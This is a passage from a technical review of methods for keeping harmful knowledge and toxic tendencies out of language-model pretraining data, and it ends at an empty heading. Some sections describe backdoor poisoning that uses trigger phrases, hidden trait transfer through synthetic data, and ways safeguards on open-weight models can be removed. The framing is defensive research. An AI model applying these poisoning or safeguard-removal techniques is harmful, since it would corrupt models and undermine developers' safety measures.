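Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained language models with about a billion parameters on mixtures of C4, a cleaned web corpus, and text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and varied the 4chan text from 0% to 25% of the total, in steps of 5%. They trained two models on each mixture to reduce the effect of chance.

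As expected, more 4chan text generally made the models' output more toxic. This pattern changed when the team applied steering, which shifts the model's activations while it generates text, without changing its weights. Here, the shift was away from a direction associated with toxicity. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, and the loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

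| | Clean text only: toxicity | Clean text only: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

With weak steering, the model trained partly on 4chan was less than half as toxic as the clean one, at almost the same loss. Strong steering lowered its toxicity further but degraded its language more than the clean model's. The benefit shrank when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, although the steered models stayed less toxic than the clean one.

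Li and colleagues explain this through what they call entanglement. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in its activations. It has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. If each concept *i* has a direction *v*ᵢ of length one, its entanglement is the largest overlap with any other concept:

*E*ᵢ = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|

An entanglement value near 0 means the concept has a direction almost to itself, and a value near 1 means it shares its direction with something else. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, a rare kind of sequence was highly entangled and became less so as more examples of it were added. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has seen little of it can't be pushed away from it without disturbing harmless concepts. In line with this, simple classifiers reading the activations of the larger models detected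 toxic text slightly better in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the clean one.

The benefit also appeared with other methods, but its size varied. After direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the clean model had a toxicity score of 38.9 and the model trained with 10% 4chan text had a score of 27.5. After ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, the two were only about 1.6 points apart.

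The 10% figure won't carry over directly, because these models are small and real web text is not a blend of a cleaned corpus and one notorious forum. Li and colleagues say developers should find the right amount of toxic data by experiment. Adding toxic data is also riskier for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can switch off the steering, which leaves a model more toxic than one trained on the cleaned corpus alone.

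### Deleting, rewriting and labeling

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared deleting harmful material with several ways of keeping it in altered form. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. After pretraining, they taught every model to refuse harmful requests, and all of them did so almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned the models on school math problems, unrelated to safety, and measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

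The model trained on unfiltered text complied 38.8% of the time. The model trained only on text with a score of 0 did worse, at 43.8%. Maini and colleagues suggest that the second model had never seen unsafe patterns and so had not learned how to respond to them.

They then added altered versions of the harmful text to the safe text, one kind at a time:

- **Rewritten text.** Another AI model rewrote moderately harmful pages to add context. A listing for a postcard of a lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The compliance rate fell to 33.6%.
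- **Refusals.** The most harmful pages became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why. The rate fell to 25.1%.
- **Moral education.** The dialogues also became articles about the ethics of the subject. The rate fell to 20.0%.

Labeling harmful passages produced the largest single improvement. The team inserted a marker at random positions in these passages, so that the model learned to associate the marker with such text. When the model generated an answer, the software dropped the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker. Compliance fell to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the team introduced the marker only during later fine-tuning, so introducing it early evidently mattered.

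These results seem to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering outlasted every other safeguard, because the studies measured different things. Maini and colleagues counted how often a model went along with a harmful request, so a model that agreed to give instructions and then produced nonsense would fail. The same model would look safe on a test of knowledge.

*Deep Ignorance* hypothesizes that filtering works better for scientific knowledge than for tendencies, such as being rude or going along with requests. Almost any text can teach a tendency, and acting on one takes no precise facts. A model may even need to have seen bad behavior in order to avoid it. Scientific knowledge, however, disappears with the few documents that teach it. The paper calls this explanation speculative. To probe it, the researchers attacked some of Maini and colleagues' models and found that the filtered versions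 did not consistently resist fine-tuning any better than unfiltered ones.

The image experiments by Friedrich and colleagues fit this hypothesis. Models generated more nudity and sexual content, which a model must have seen in order to draw, when it made up a larger share of their training data. Hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship to their share, perhaps because context, rather than any one object, makes a scene hateful. The hypothesis still lacks a direct test, since the text studies used different models, data and attacks, and none filtered for both knowledge and tendency in the same family of models.

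A developer that accepts the hypothesis would delete documents that teach dangerous skills and keep a modest amount of abusive text, with labels or added context. A developer of an open-weight model has a stronger reason to use labeling or rewriting during pretraining, because safeguards added later are easier to remove.

### When a model writes the replacement

Rewriting raises another problem, because the model that does it may pass on its own traits, even ones the text doesn't mention. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on the numbers alone. The student then named owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often, even though the team had filtered out any mention of the trait. Teachers with broadly harmful behavior passed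 that on as well.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested something closer to what Maini and colleagues did with web text. They told a teacher model to love an animal and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects as faithfully as possible. Another model discarded every paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, students' preference for dolphins was 19 points higher than that of students of a neutral teacher, and their preference for eagles was 11 points higher. Elephants and wolves showed only small effects, and owls no significant one. When the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased sentences insulting dolphins, its students' preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points.

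A text filter can't catch this, because the text looks fine. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording where synthetic data came from and testing the model that wrote it. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) makes a similar recommendation, based on experiments in which the choice of generating model and the prompts given to it affected which traits the student model picked up. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect in models that process images.

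How much this matters for pretraining is disputed. Most demonstrations used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the transfer disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights, and mostly disappeared when they changed the standing instructions that accompanied the training examples. They concluded that the effect is fragile.

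*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected part of this in November. Nief and colleagues had reported that transfer was strongest with medium-sized add-ons. Feng and colleagues adjusted the training speed separately for each size and found that transfer was strongest with the smallest. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights retrained.

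They also found that more distinct examples strengthened the transfer, and that full fine-tuning could pass on the trait if the data was orders of magnitude larger. Pretraining adjusts all the weights, which weakens the effect, but it also uses vastly more data, which strengthens it. These studies don't settle which factor matters more, because they all fine-tuned existing models. The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model, which is reassuring for Maini and colleagues, who used Meta's Llama model to rewrite text for a model they trained from scratch.

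### How much biology to give up

Removal works best for dual-use science, where the dispute is over how much to remove. In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided not to rely on data filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Wei granted that keeping this knowledge out of a model is appealing because it would protect against jailbreaks and stolen weights.

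But when Anthropic removed only information directly about such weapons, Wei wrote, the model's abilities changed fairly little. Broader filtering gave mixed results. To work, it would probably have had to remove a very wide range of biology and chemistry, and Wei doubted that the lower risk would be worth the loss to beneficial research. Wei also expected filtering training data to matter less as models look things up for themselves. Anthropic had tried filtering the material models look up too, but did not find that this gave enough assurance. The company preferred classifiers that screen prompts and answers, which it can update whenever a new attack appears.

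The small effect of narrow filtering is consistent with Anthropic's 2025 experiment, but Wei gave no figures and did not describe the filters or the tests.

Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work for *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but replied that it left out most of what one would need to judge it. He wanted to know how much dangerous ability the filters had removed relative to the neighboring knowledge lost. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or several stages of filtering, whether the tests resembled textbook questions or practical tasks, and whether the company had run the experiments at full scale or extrapolated from simpler ones.

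Another missing detail is whether Anthropic replaced the data it removed. Filtering out documents about biological threats also reduces the amount of biology in the corpus, so the model may get worse at harmless biology. In O'Brien's experience, adding extra general biology prevents most of that loss. If Anthropic didn't do this, some of the decline that Wei described may have come from having less biology overall rather than from losing the dangerous material.

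O'Brien also questioned whether everyone needs the same model. The developer could train one model on filtered data and release it to the general public, who rarely need advanced virology. It could then continue pretraining a copy on the removed material and offer that copy only to registered scientists. This takes less compute than training two models from the start, because the two models share most of their training.

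Wei and O'Brien disagree less than they appear to. Wei was describing a company that keeps its models on its own servers and can screen every request. O'Brien accepted that the trade-off is debatable in that case and that crude filtering is hard to make precise, but pointed out that developers can't screen requests to open-weight models once people have downloaded them. Wei was also open to filtering subjects with few beneficial uses, such as research on how to control AI systems.

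On tool use, Wei has the stronger argument, because better replacement data won't stop a filtered model from using dangerous information that a search adds to its prompt. How filtering scales to larger models is still an open question. O'Brien said that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research wanted to measure this but lacked the computing power.

### Knowledge that a developer can switch off

O'Brien's copy for scientists still requires a second round of pretraining. Researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic have tried to get both versions from one run with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that gives the model a separate compartment for each sensitive subject. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes filtering as a blunt instrument because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities.

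GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer of the model and divides them into groups, one for each subject. Training on ordinary text proceeds as usual. On virology text, the model can still use its general knowledge to predict the next word, but the software freezes the general weights and adjusts only the virology group. Knowledge of virology therefore builds up there instead of spreading through the network. After training, the developer can delete the group from the public version and keep it for a vetted laboratory. With four subjects, each of which can be kept or deleted, one training run produces 16 different models.

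The researchers tried this on children's stories sorted by topic, and then on a realistic mixture of web text, code and scientific papers, where the sensitive subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Deleting a group worked about as well as never training on the subject, without reducing the model's general performance. When they tried to restore the lost knowledge by training on a small amount of harmful data, GRAM resisted about as well as filtering did. They repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the difference between a model with the group and one without it grew with size.

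These results are preliminary, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with a practical task. Curators using GRAM still have to decide how broad the restricted category should be, because someone must label each text as virology or not. A sensitive text without the label trains the general weights. Anthropic also acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too mixed up with general knowledge for any method to separate.

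Mistakes do less damage with this approach than with deletion. If a developer classifies too much biology as virology, scientists with the full version lose nothing, but the public version loses everything in the group. The developer of an open-weight model has to delete the group before releasing the weights, so it faces nearly the same choice as before.

### Controlling the data before developers get it

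Filtering a developer's training data doesn't stop an attacker from collecting the same data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes restricting the most dangerous biological data at its source. It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) based on what an AI system could learn from the data. The levels are named after laboratory safety levels but don't correspond to them.

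| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is most biological data | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users with managed access, whose activity the provider logs |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users whose identity the provider has confirmed |
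| BDL-3 | How easily viruses that are likely to infect people spread, how severe they are, and how they evade immunity or treatment | Users with approval for a specific purpose |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Users who have passed screening in advance |

At the upper two levels, scientists would work inside a trusted research environment, a secure system where they can run their code on the data but can't take the data out. Reviewers would check results before the results leave the system. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, but not for training large AI models.

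The scheme is based on evidence that biological models are limited by access to the right data. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, left the genomes of viruses that infect complex organisms out of its training data, and it did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Its predictions improved when researchers fine-tuned it on such viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues take this as a reason to control the data an attacker would need for fine-tuning, and argue that doing so would make it safer to release biological models openly.

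They want an independent board of experts to write the classification rules, with fixed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. The rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) brought the debate to a wider scientific readership in the journal *Science*.

The proposal covers only newly created data, not the virus sequences that are already public. It also assumes that a model can acquire a dangerous ability only from data closely tied to that ability. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that some models already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will thrive, without the laboratory measurements that fill the higher levels. If models generalize well enough from ordinary sequences, the levels would need revising.

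Access controls could also slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, examines how the scheme would have worked in the first days of that outbreak. The proposal would lift restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant ongoing outbreak. That helps only if officials recognize the outbreak quickly, and early in an epidemic they may not.

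The levels are less directly useful to language model developers because they classify laboratory data, not articles or web pages. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for testing when models should refuse biology questions, is more useful to them. It sorts sensitive topics into categories and recommends that developers remove one category from pretraining data and have models refuse questions about it. Another category would stay available to verified scientists with oversight from their institutions. Other fields already verify users through their institutions, but according to *BioTIER*, nobody has systematically deployed such checks for AI and biosecurity.

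## Finding the material in a web-scale corpus

Once a developer has defined a restricted category, a program has to apply the definition to every document in the corpus. The web text used in *Deep Ignorance* came to about 410 million documents, and companies train on far more. People can't read that many documents, and running a capable AI model on all of them is too expensive. Developers therefore run cheap, crude filters on everything, then use slower, more careful ones only on the documents that the first filters flagged.

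### Choosing sources and blocking addresses

Developers can avoid some harmful material by never collecting it. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) describes two earlier examples. Google trained BERT, an early language model, on Wikipedia and a collection of books and ran no further checks. OpenWebText, a later corpus, included only pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes.

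Using only reputable sources does little to keep out dual-use science, because scientists publish it in those sources. The papers that *Deep Ignorance* aimed to exclude came from PubMed, a database of medical research. A short list of trusted sources also yields too little text to train a large model.

A developer that crawls more widely can block web addresses. RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models, excludes sites on a semi-automatically compiled blocklist. Checking a page against such a list takes almost no computation and works well for sites devoted to one kind of material, such as pornography. It misses new sites and harmful pages on mostly harmless sites, such as a forum where one thread in a thousand is dangerous.

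Developers often train on web snapshots that are years old. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) mention a book with instructions for making chemical weapons that was freely available online and dropped out of search indexes only recently, so they expect excerpts to have ended up in training data. Blocking a site today removes such copies only if the developer also applies the new blocklist to old snapshots. The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, did this for sites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, deleting them from all their datasets, including text collected before the owners objected (*Apertus*, 2025). A list of harmful sites could be applied the same way.

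### Matching known illegal images

Child-protection organizations keep databases of hashes of images that their analysts have confirmed as illegal, and developers check each image in their corpus against these databases. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so developers also use perceptual hashes, which depend on what the picture looks like and change little when it is resized or compressed. Developers accept near matches to catch altered copies. Looser matching flags more innocent pictures, and Amazon has acknowledged flagging some material by mistake.

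Matching takes little compute, but it finds only images that an analyst has already seen. A newly made photograph or AI-generated image has no entry in the database, so finding it requires a classifier.

Outsiders know little about how well such classifiers work, because the law also keeps most researchers from testing them on abuse images.

### Building a keyword list

Searching for words is the way to judge the content of text itself that takes the least compute. *Deep Ignorance* started with 15,231 papers that experts had identified as related to biological threats. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing, then checked that each was relevant to biological risk by itself. To exclude terms too common in general biology, the team kept only those for which the threat-related papers made up at least 40% of the occurrences. This left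 6,178 terms.

The search runs on ordinary processors, without AI chips. It found two or more of the terms in 8.42% of the pretraining documents (about 35 million), and the filter deleted those documents.

On the team's test documents, the list had a recall of 98%. Its precision was 58% on documents from the expert-sorted papers and 44% when the test also included web pages. Precision was low because of the terms on the list. A random sample includes "bioinformatics", "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", and a news story about vaccines could easily contain two of them.

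The recall is less reassuring because the test consisted mostly of scientific papers and AI-written versions of them, which are full of technical terms. The list had already flagged every web page in the test, so none of them could count as a miss. The list would probably miss a page that explained the same biology in plain words, and the test couldn't measure how often this happens.

Lists can be much cruder than this one. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues searched the Apertus training data for 17 chemicals associated with weapons and explosives, including glycerine and nitric acid. That is reasonable when people will review the results, but deleting every page that mentions glycerine would also remove a lot of harmless text about soap.

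### Adding a classifier

The classifier in the "weak" version of the filter is based on ModernBERT, a small language model, and is applied only to documents that the list has flagged. It uses context, so it can distinguish a vaccine news story from a laboratory protocol. The team trained it on 198,184 labeled documents. To make it useful beyond scientific papers, they had an AI model rewrite some of the papers as lectures, exams and articles.

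The classifier gives each part of a document a score between 0 and 1, and the filter removes the document if any part exceeds a threshold. The team set the threshold low, at 0.0105, because it preferred losing harmless documents to keeping harmful ones. In the final stage of training, which had a higher share of academic papers, the list flagged 9.36% of the documents, and the classifier confirmed about half of them. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed 2.02% of the final-stage documents and 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

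The team estimates that filtering both stages of training this way added 0.83% to the computation. That includes running the classifier, but about half went to generating the AI-written examples and just under 30% to reading the flagged documents.

The estimate counts arithmetic operations, but filtering's share is higher when measured by time on the chips. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 chips, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours, which is about 18% of the roughly 15,600 chip-hours that training one model took. The share is probably higher because running a small model over many documents of uneven length uses the chips inefficiently. Filtering is still practical, since a developer can train many models on a corpus that it has filtered once.

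### Why most removed documents are harmless

Because harmful documents are so rare, even an accurate filter can remove mostly harmless ones. Suppose 0.1% of a corpus of one billion documents, or one million, are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful documents (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate) would remove 950,000 harmful documents and about 10 million harmless ones.

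- It removes 95% of 1,000,000 harmful documents, or 950,000, and misses 50,000.
- It removes 1% of 999,000,000 harmless documents, or 9,990,000.
- Its precision is 950,000 ÷ (950,000 + 9,990,000), or about 8.7%.

More than nine out of ten removed documents are harmless. A second filter can greatly reduce that share. Suppose it runs only on the 10.94 million flagged documents, finds 95% of the harmful ones, and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones. Its false positive rate is five times the first filter's because the harmless documents that reach it are the ones that look harmful, which are harder to classify.

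| | One filter | Two filters |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents removed | 950,000 | 902,500 |
| Harmful documents missed | 50,000 | 97,500 |
| Harmless documents removed | 9,990,000 | 499,500 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 64.4% |
| Recall | 95% | 90.3% |

The second filter saves 95% of the harmless documents it receives but nearly doubles the number of misses, because either filter can now miss a harmful document. A developer can offset this by loosening the first filter. With a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 8%, the first filter would send about 81 million documents to the second. Together they would miss only 59,500 harmful documents and remove about 4 million harmless ones. The *Deep Ignorance* list works in roughly this way, flagging documents broadly with little compute and leaving the finer judgment to the classifier.

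The list's precision also depends on how common harmful documents are. The 44% comes from a test in which more than a third of the documents were threat-related, a much larger share than on the web. If 0.94% of the pretraining documents were harmful, as the stricter classifier setting indicated, only about one in nine of the documents the list removed was harmful.

The low-precision filter in the example wrongly flags 9.99 million documents, which is only 1% of the harmless corpus, but the errors are concentrated in certain subjects. A filter for biological threats makes most of its mistakes on biology, so if the corpus holds 20 million biology pages, it could remove nearly half of them. For the weak filter, the *Deep Ignorance* team filled the gap in the final training stage with documents that the list had flagged and the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of science about the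 same.

### Review by a large model or a person

Chen and colleagues compared several ways of finding text about CBRN weapons. Matching a list of names took the least compute, followed by a simple statistical classifier based on word pairs, then a small language model fine-tuned for the task. The methods that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, took the most. In one of these, Claude followed written instructions on what to flag.

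They scored most of the methods by F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The large model scored 0.96 and the small one 0.94. The large model took too much compute to run over the whole corpus, so the small one did the main filtering. Using the large model only as a second check should have been feasible, but that setup did not make models any worse at weapons questions.

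Chen and colleagues have doubts about their test documents, which may look quite different from real web pages. They had no labeled data, so they used AI-written answers to harmless science questions and to weapons questions. F1 also depends on how common harmful documents are. The single filter in the example above would score 0.97 on a test set where half the documents were harmful, and 0.16 on the billion-document corpus.

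People mainly check samples. Chen and colleagues read some of the documents that their filter had flagged and found that these matched what they wanted to remove. This gives an idea of precision but not of recall, because the harmful documents that the filter missed are among those it did not flag. In the example, one filter leaves about 989 million documents, of which 50,000 are harmful, so a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 of the remaining documents, on average, to find one miss.

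People cannot feasibly review every flagged document at this scale. At one minute per document, reviewing the 10.94 million in the example would take about 180,000 hours, or 90 years of full-time work.

Developers have handed much of the labeling to AI models, which spares people from reading disturbing material all day. Experts had sorted only about 37% of the documents that trained the *Deep Ignorance* classifier. The rest were AI-written rewrites or web pages that Llama had labeled. Rathi and Radford, who filtered out medical knowledge, also relied on AI-generated labels. A classifier trained this way learns the labeling model's mistakes, and few people are in a position to notice them. Rathi and Radford also used labeling models far more capable than the ones they were training, and they expect difficulty for a company training the most capable model in the world, because it has no stronger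 model to do the labeling.

### When the missed documents matter

Missing fifty thousand documents in a billion could still do harm, because a study of deliberate sabotage found that a few hundred documents can be enough to change a model's behavior. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained model wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish.

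The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens, but this didn't weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues had expected two competing effects, since larger models train on more clean data but also learn more from each example. In practice the two roughly canceled out.

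The team also fine-tuned an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered, not their share of the data. Souly and colleagues point out that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data, so an attacker could try to poison the data through them.

A safety filter would probably not stop such an attack. A keyword list for biological threats probably wouldn't flag gibberish. A quality filter might, but an attacker could write more normal-looking text. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the attacks, but the team couldn't say what determines how long a planted behavior lasts.

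The poisoning result doesn't show that the 50,000 misses in the example are 200 times as many as it takes to do harm. Poisoned documents all teach the model the same simple response to a trigger, and because the trigger appears nowhere else in the corpus, nothing contradicts them. Ordinary harmful documents are varied, and the model learns from them alongside everything else. In the image experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, the share of unsafe pictures mattered rather than the number, the opposite of the poisoning result.

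The effect of unsafe images also depended on what they showed. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the original corpus but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 percentage points that unsafe images added to the rate of unsafe output. Nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points. A filter that misses a thousand nude images therefore raises that rate more than one that misses a thousand images of weapons.

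Technical knowledge probably falls somewhere between the two cases. At 1,000 tokens each, the 50,000 missed documents would hold 50 million tokens. Six times as many did not bring the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models level with the unfiltered one, so scattered misses may restore only part of an ability. But one missed document with a complete protocol could matter much more than a thousand passing mentions, and a larger model might need to see it fewer times. Glarou and Jaggi note that they didn't vary the quality of the classifier in their experiments, so they can't say how sensitive filtering is to subtopics that a classifier overlooks.

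### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter makes one decision about a whole page. If an article on farming has one paragraph about a livestock virus, the filter must either discard the entire article or keep that paragraph. In February 2026, Rathi and Radford published a method that avoids this by classifying each token separately. They tried two ways of handling the flagged tokens. With loss masking, the model reads them, but the training software doesn't adjust the weights to predict them. With removal, the software also replaces the flagged tokens with a blank marker, so the model never sees them.

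Labeling individual words is the hard part, because "virus" can be a medical or a computer security term depending on the sentence. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many components, most of which respond to a recognizable theme. An AI model described each component and picked out about 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. Rathi and Radford then extended the label to neighboring tokens with weaker activation, so that the filter would catch all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". This method was too slow for the whole corpus, so they used the labels to train a small classifier with 224 million parameters, which reads the text in both directions.

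One comparison of filtering by token and filtering by document used models with 521 million parameters and removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering by token reduced the models' ability in biology less than filtering by document did.

The advantage grew with model size. Rathi and Radford measured it by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, their largest size, removing whole documents left the model as good at this as an unfiltered one trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. Removing tokens left it as good as one trained with less than a seven-thousandth. Both reductions were smaller for smaller models. The 7,000-fold figure is less certain because the models compared span only about a hundredfold range in computation, so it seems to be an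 extrapolation.

When the team randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, while further increases made less difference. Even before the flips, the best classifier disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold so that it removes almost everything suspicious. This also removes a lot of harmless text, but a large enough model can learn general subjects from what remains. In the experiments, larger models trained on this data came closer to knowing everything except medicine, although the models were somewhat worse in all subjects.

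Token classifiers also worked well when trained on rough labels. Rathi and Radford gave every word the label of its whole sentence or document, and the classifier was only slightly worse than one trained on word-by-word labels. They then trained a weak classifier and used its output to train a stronger one, which did better than the weak one at the token level but worse at the document level. Being able to use rough labels could help in fields such as weapons research, where few people are qualified to label text and even fewer are allowed to share it.

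The classifier finds words about a subject, but developers want to remove text that makes the model better at it, and the two aren't always the same. The classifier also has to process the whole corpus because no keyword list narrows it down first. Rathi and Radford therefore kept it small and estimated that it uses a small fraction of the compute needed for pretraining.

### Errors that fall unevenly

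Filters also make more mistakes about some people than about others. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven common filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English web pages. They found the names of people with Wikipedia pages and looked up their gender and origin. The "post-colonial" group covers people from formerly colonized countries and minorities in Western ones, such as African Americans. They counted how many mentions each filter would remove.

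| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API (classifier) | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText (classifier) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (classifier) | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
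| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The first five filters look for harmful text. They removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men from the same group, except for one tie under Perspective. With profanity-check, Western women lost mentions at four times the rate of Western men. Some of these removals are intended. Among Western women, the occupation removed most often was pornographic actor, which is not among that group's most common occupations in the samples. Even so, filtering leaves less text about women overall for training a model. The method also covers only people famous enough for Wikipedia, so it can't measure how the filters affect text about everyone else.

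The filters differ in what they flag as harmful. The most frequent matches for the Shutterstock list were sexual words, while those for HateBase, a list of hate speech terms, included "slave", "blacks" and "married to". Among the three classifiers, Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and FastText 2,649. Profanity-check flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective did, but only 35.8% of those that FastText did. FastText flagged about 44% of those that profanity-check did. A developer that swaps profanity-check for FastText, or the reverse, therefore changes most of what it removes, even though both are called toxicity filters.

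Image classifiers also differ in what they flag. At least one of three other classifiers flagged 14.7% of the images that Friedrich and colleagues' main classifier had passed, but a majority of the three flagged only 1.0%. The choice of classifier therefore partly determines what counts as harmful.

The last two filters in the table select for quality. Developers train such a filter to distinguish a trusted source's text from random web pages, then discard whatever looks too unlike the trusted text. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that these filters leave most abuse in place. The Wikipedia-based filter removed 15% of all sentences but kept 90.5% (according to the paper's table) or 93.5% (according to its text) of those that the other filters had flagged as toxic. The filter based on OpenWebText removed 45% of sentences and kept 69.3% of the toxic ones.

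By either figure, toxic sentences survived filtering more often than the average sentence, so their share of the text increased. With the OpenWebText filter, it rose by about a quarter. A developer that relies on quality filtering for safety could make its corpus slightly more toxic.

Some developers may drop quality filters anyway. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that these filters seem to matter less as developers use more computation for training, though they still help when computation is limited. But Rathi and Radford found that filters that remove a particular kind of knowledge had more effect on larger models, so developers can't assume that safety filtering will also matter less as they use more computation.

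### Languages other than English

Most of these tools work best in English. The *Deep Ignorance* team built its list for an English-language corpus, so on multilingual text the list would probably miss a Russian or Chinese paper on the same virus unless the paper contained the English or Latin terms.

Word lists for languages other than English are far shorter. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues counted the entries in the list of obscene words that Google used to clean its C4 corpus. English has 403, French 91, German 66, Arabic 38 and Thai 31. Kabyle, a Berber language spoken in Algeria, has 22, and Filipino has 14. In a second list, of slurs and discriminatory terms, English has 592 entries and Italian 21. Some languages may have fewer such words on record, but a difference this large more likely reflects how much work people have put into each list.

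Classifiers have the same problem, because they need training examples in each language. The Apertus corpus covers 1,811 languages. Its developers trained toxicity classifiers for nine of them and left text in low-resource languages, those with little digital text, unfiltered. Removing some of this scarce text would weaken the model in those languages, but leaving it unfiltered gives their speakers less protection.

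Researchers have made more progress with quality filters, and one recent classifier covers more than 100 languages. But according to *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), existing methods either need good examples in each language or have been tested only on languages with plenty of text. The English results also show that quality filters are a poor substitute for safety filters.

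Another option is to translate the text and then classify it. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) examines this approach using public toxicity classifiers and 17 languages. Translation takes far more compute per page than looking up words, so with a whole corpus a developer could translate only the pages that a lighter filter had already flagged, which for Kabyle would be a list of 22 words.

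## Checking that the ability is absent and stays absent

Precision and recall measure how well a filter sorts documents, but they don't show what a model trained on the remaining documents can do, as Chen and colleagues found when one of their filters didn't make models any worse at weapons questions. A developer therefore has to test the trained model as well as the filter, and needs evidence on three points:

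1. The model is worse at the target ability than it would have been without the filter.
2. Nearby useful abilities, such as ordinary biology in the case of a virology filter, have survived.
3. The gap persists when other people train the model further or connect it to tools.

### Finding a fair comparison

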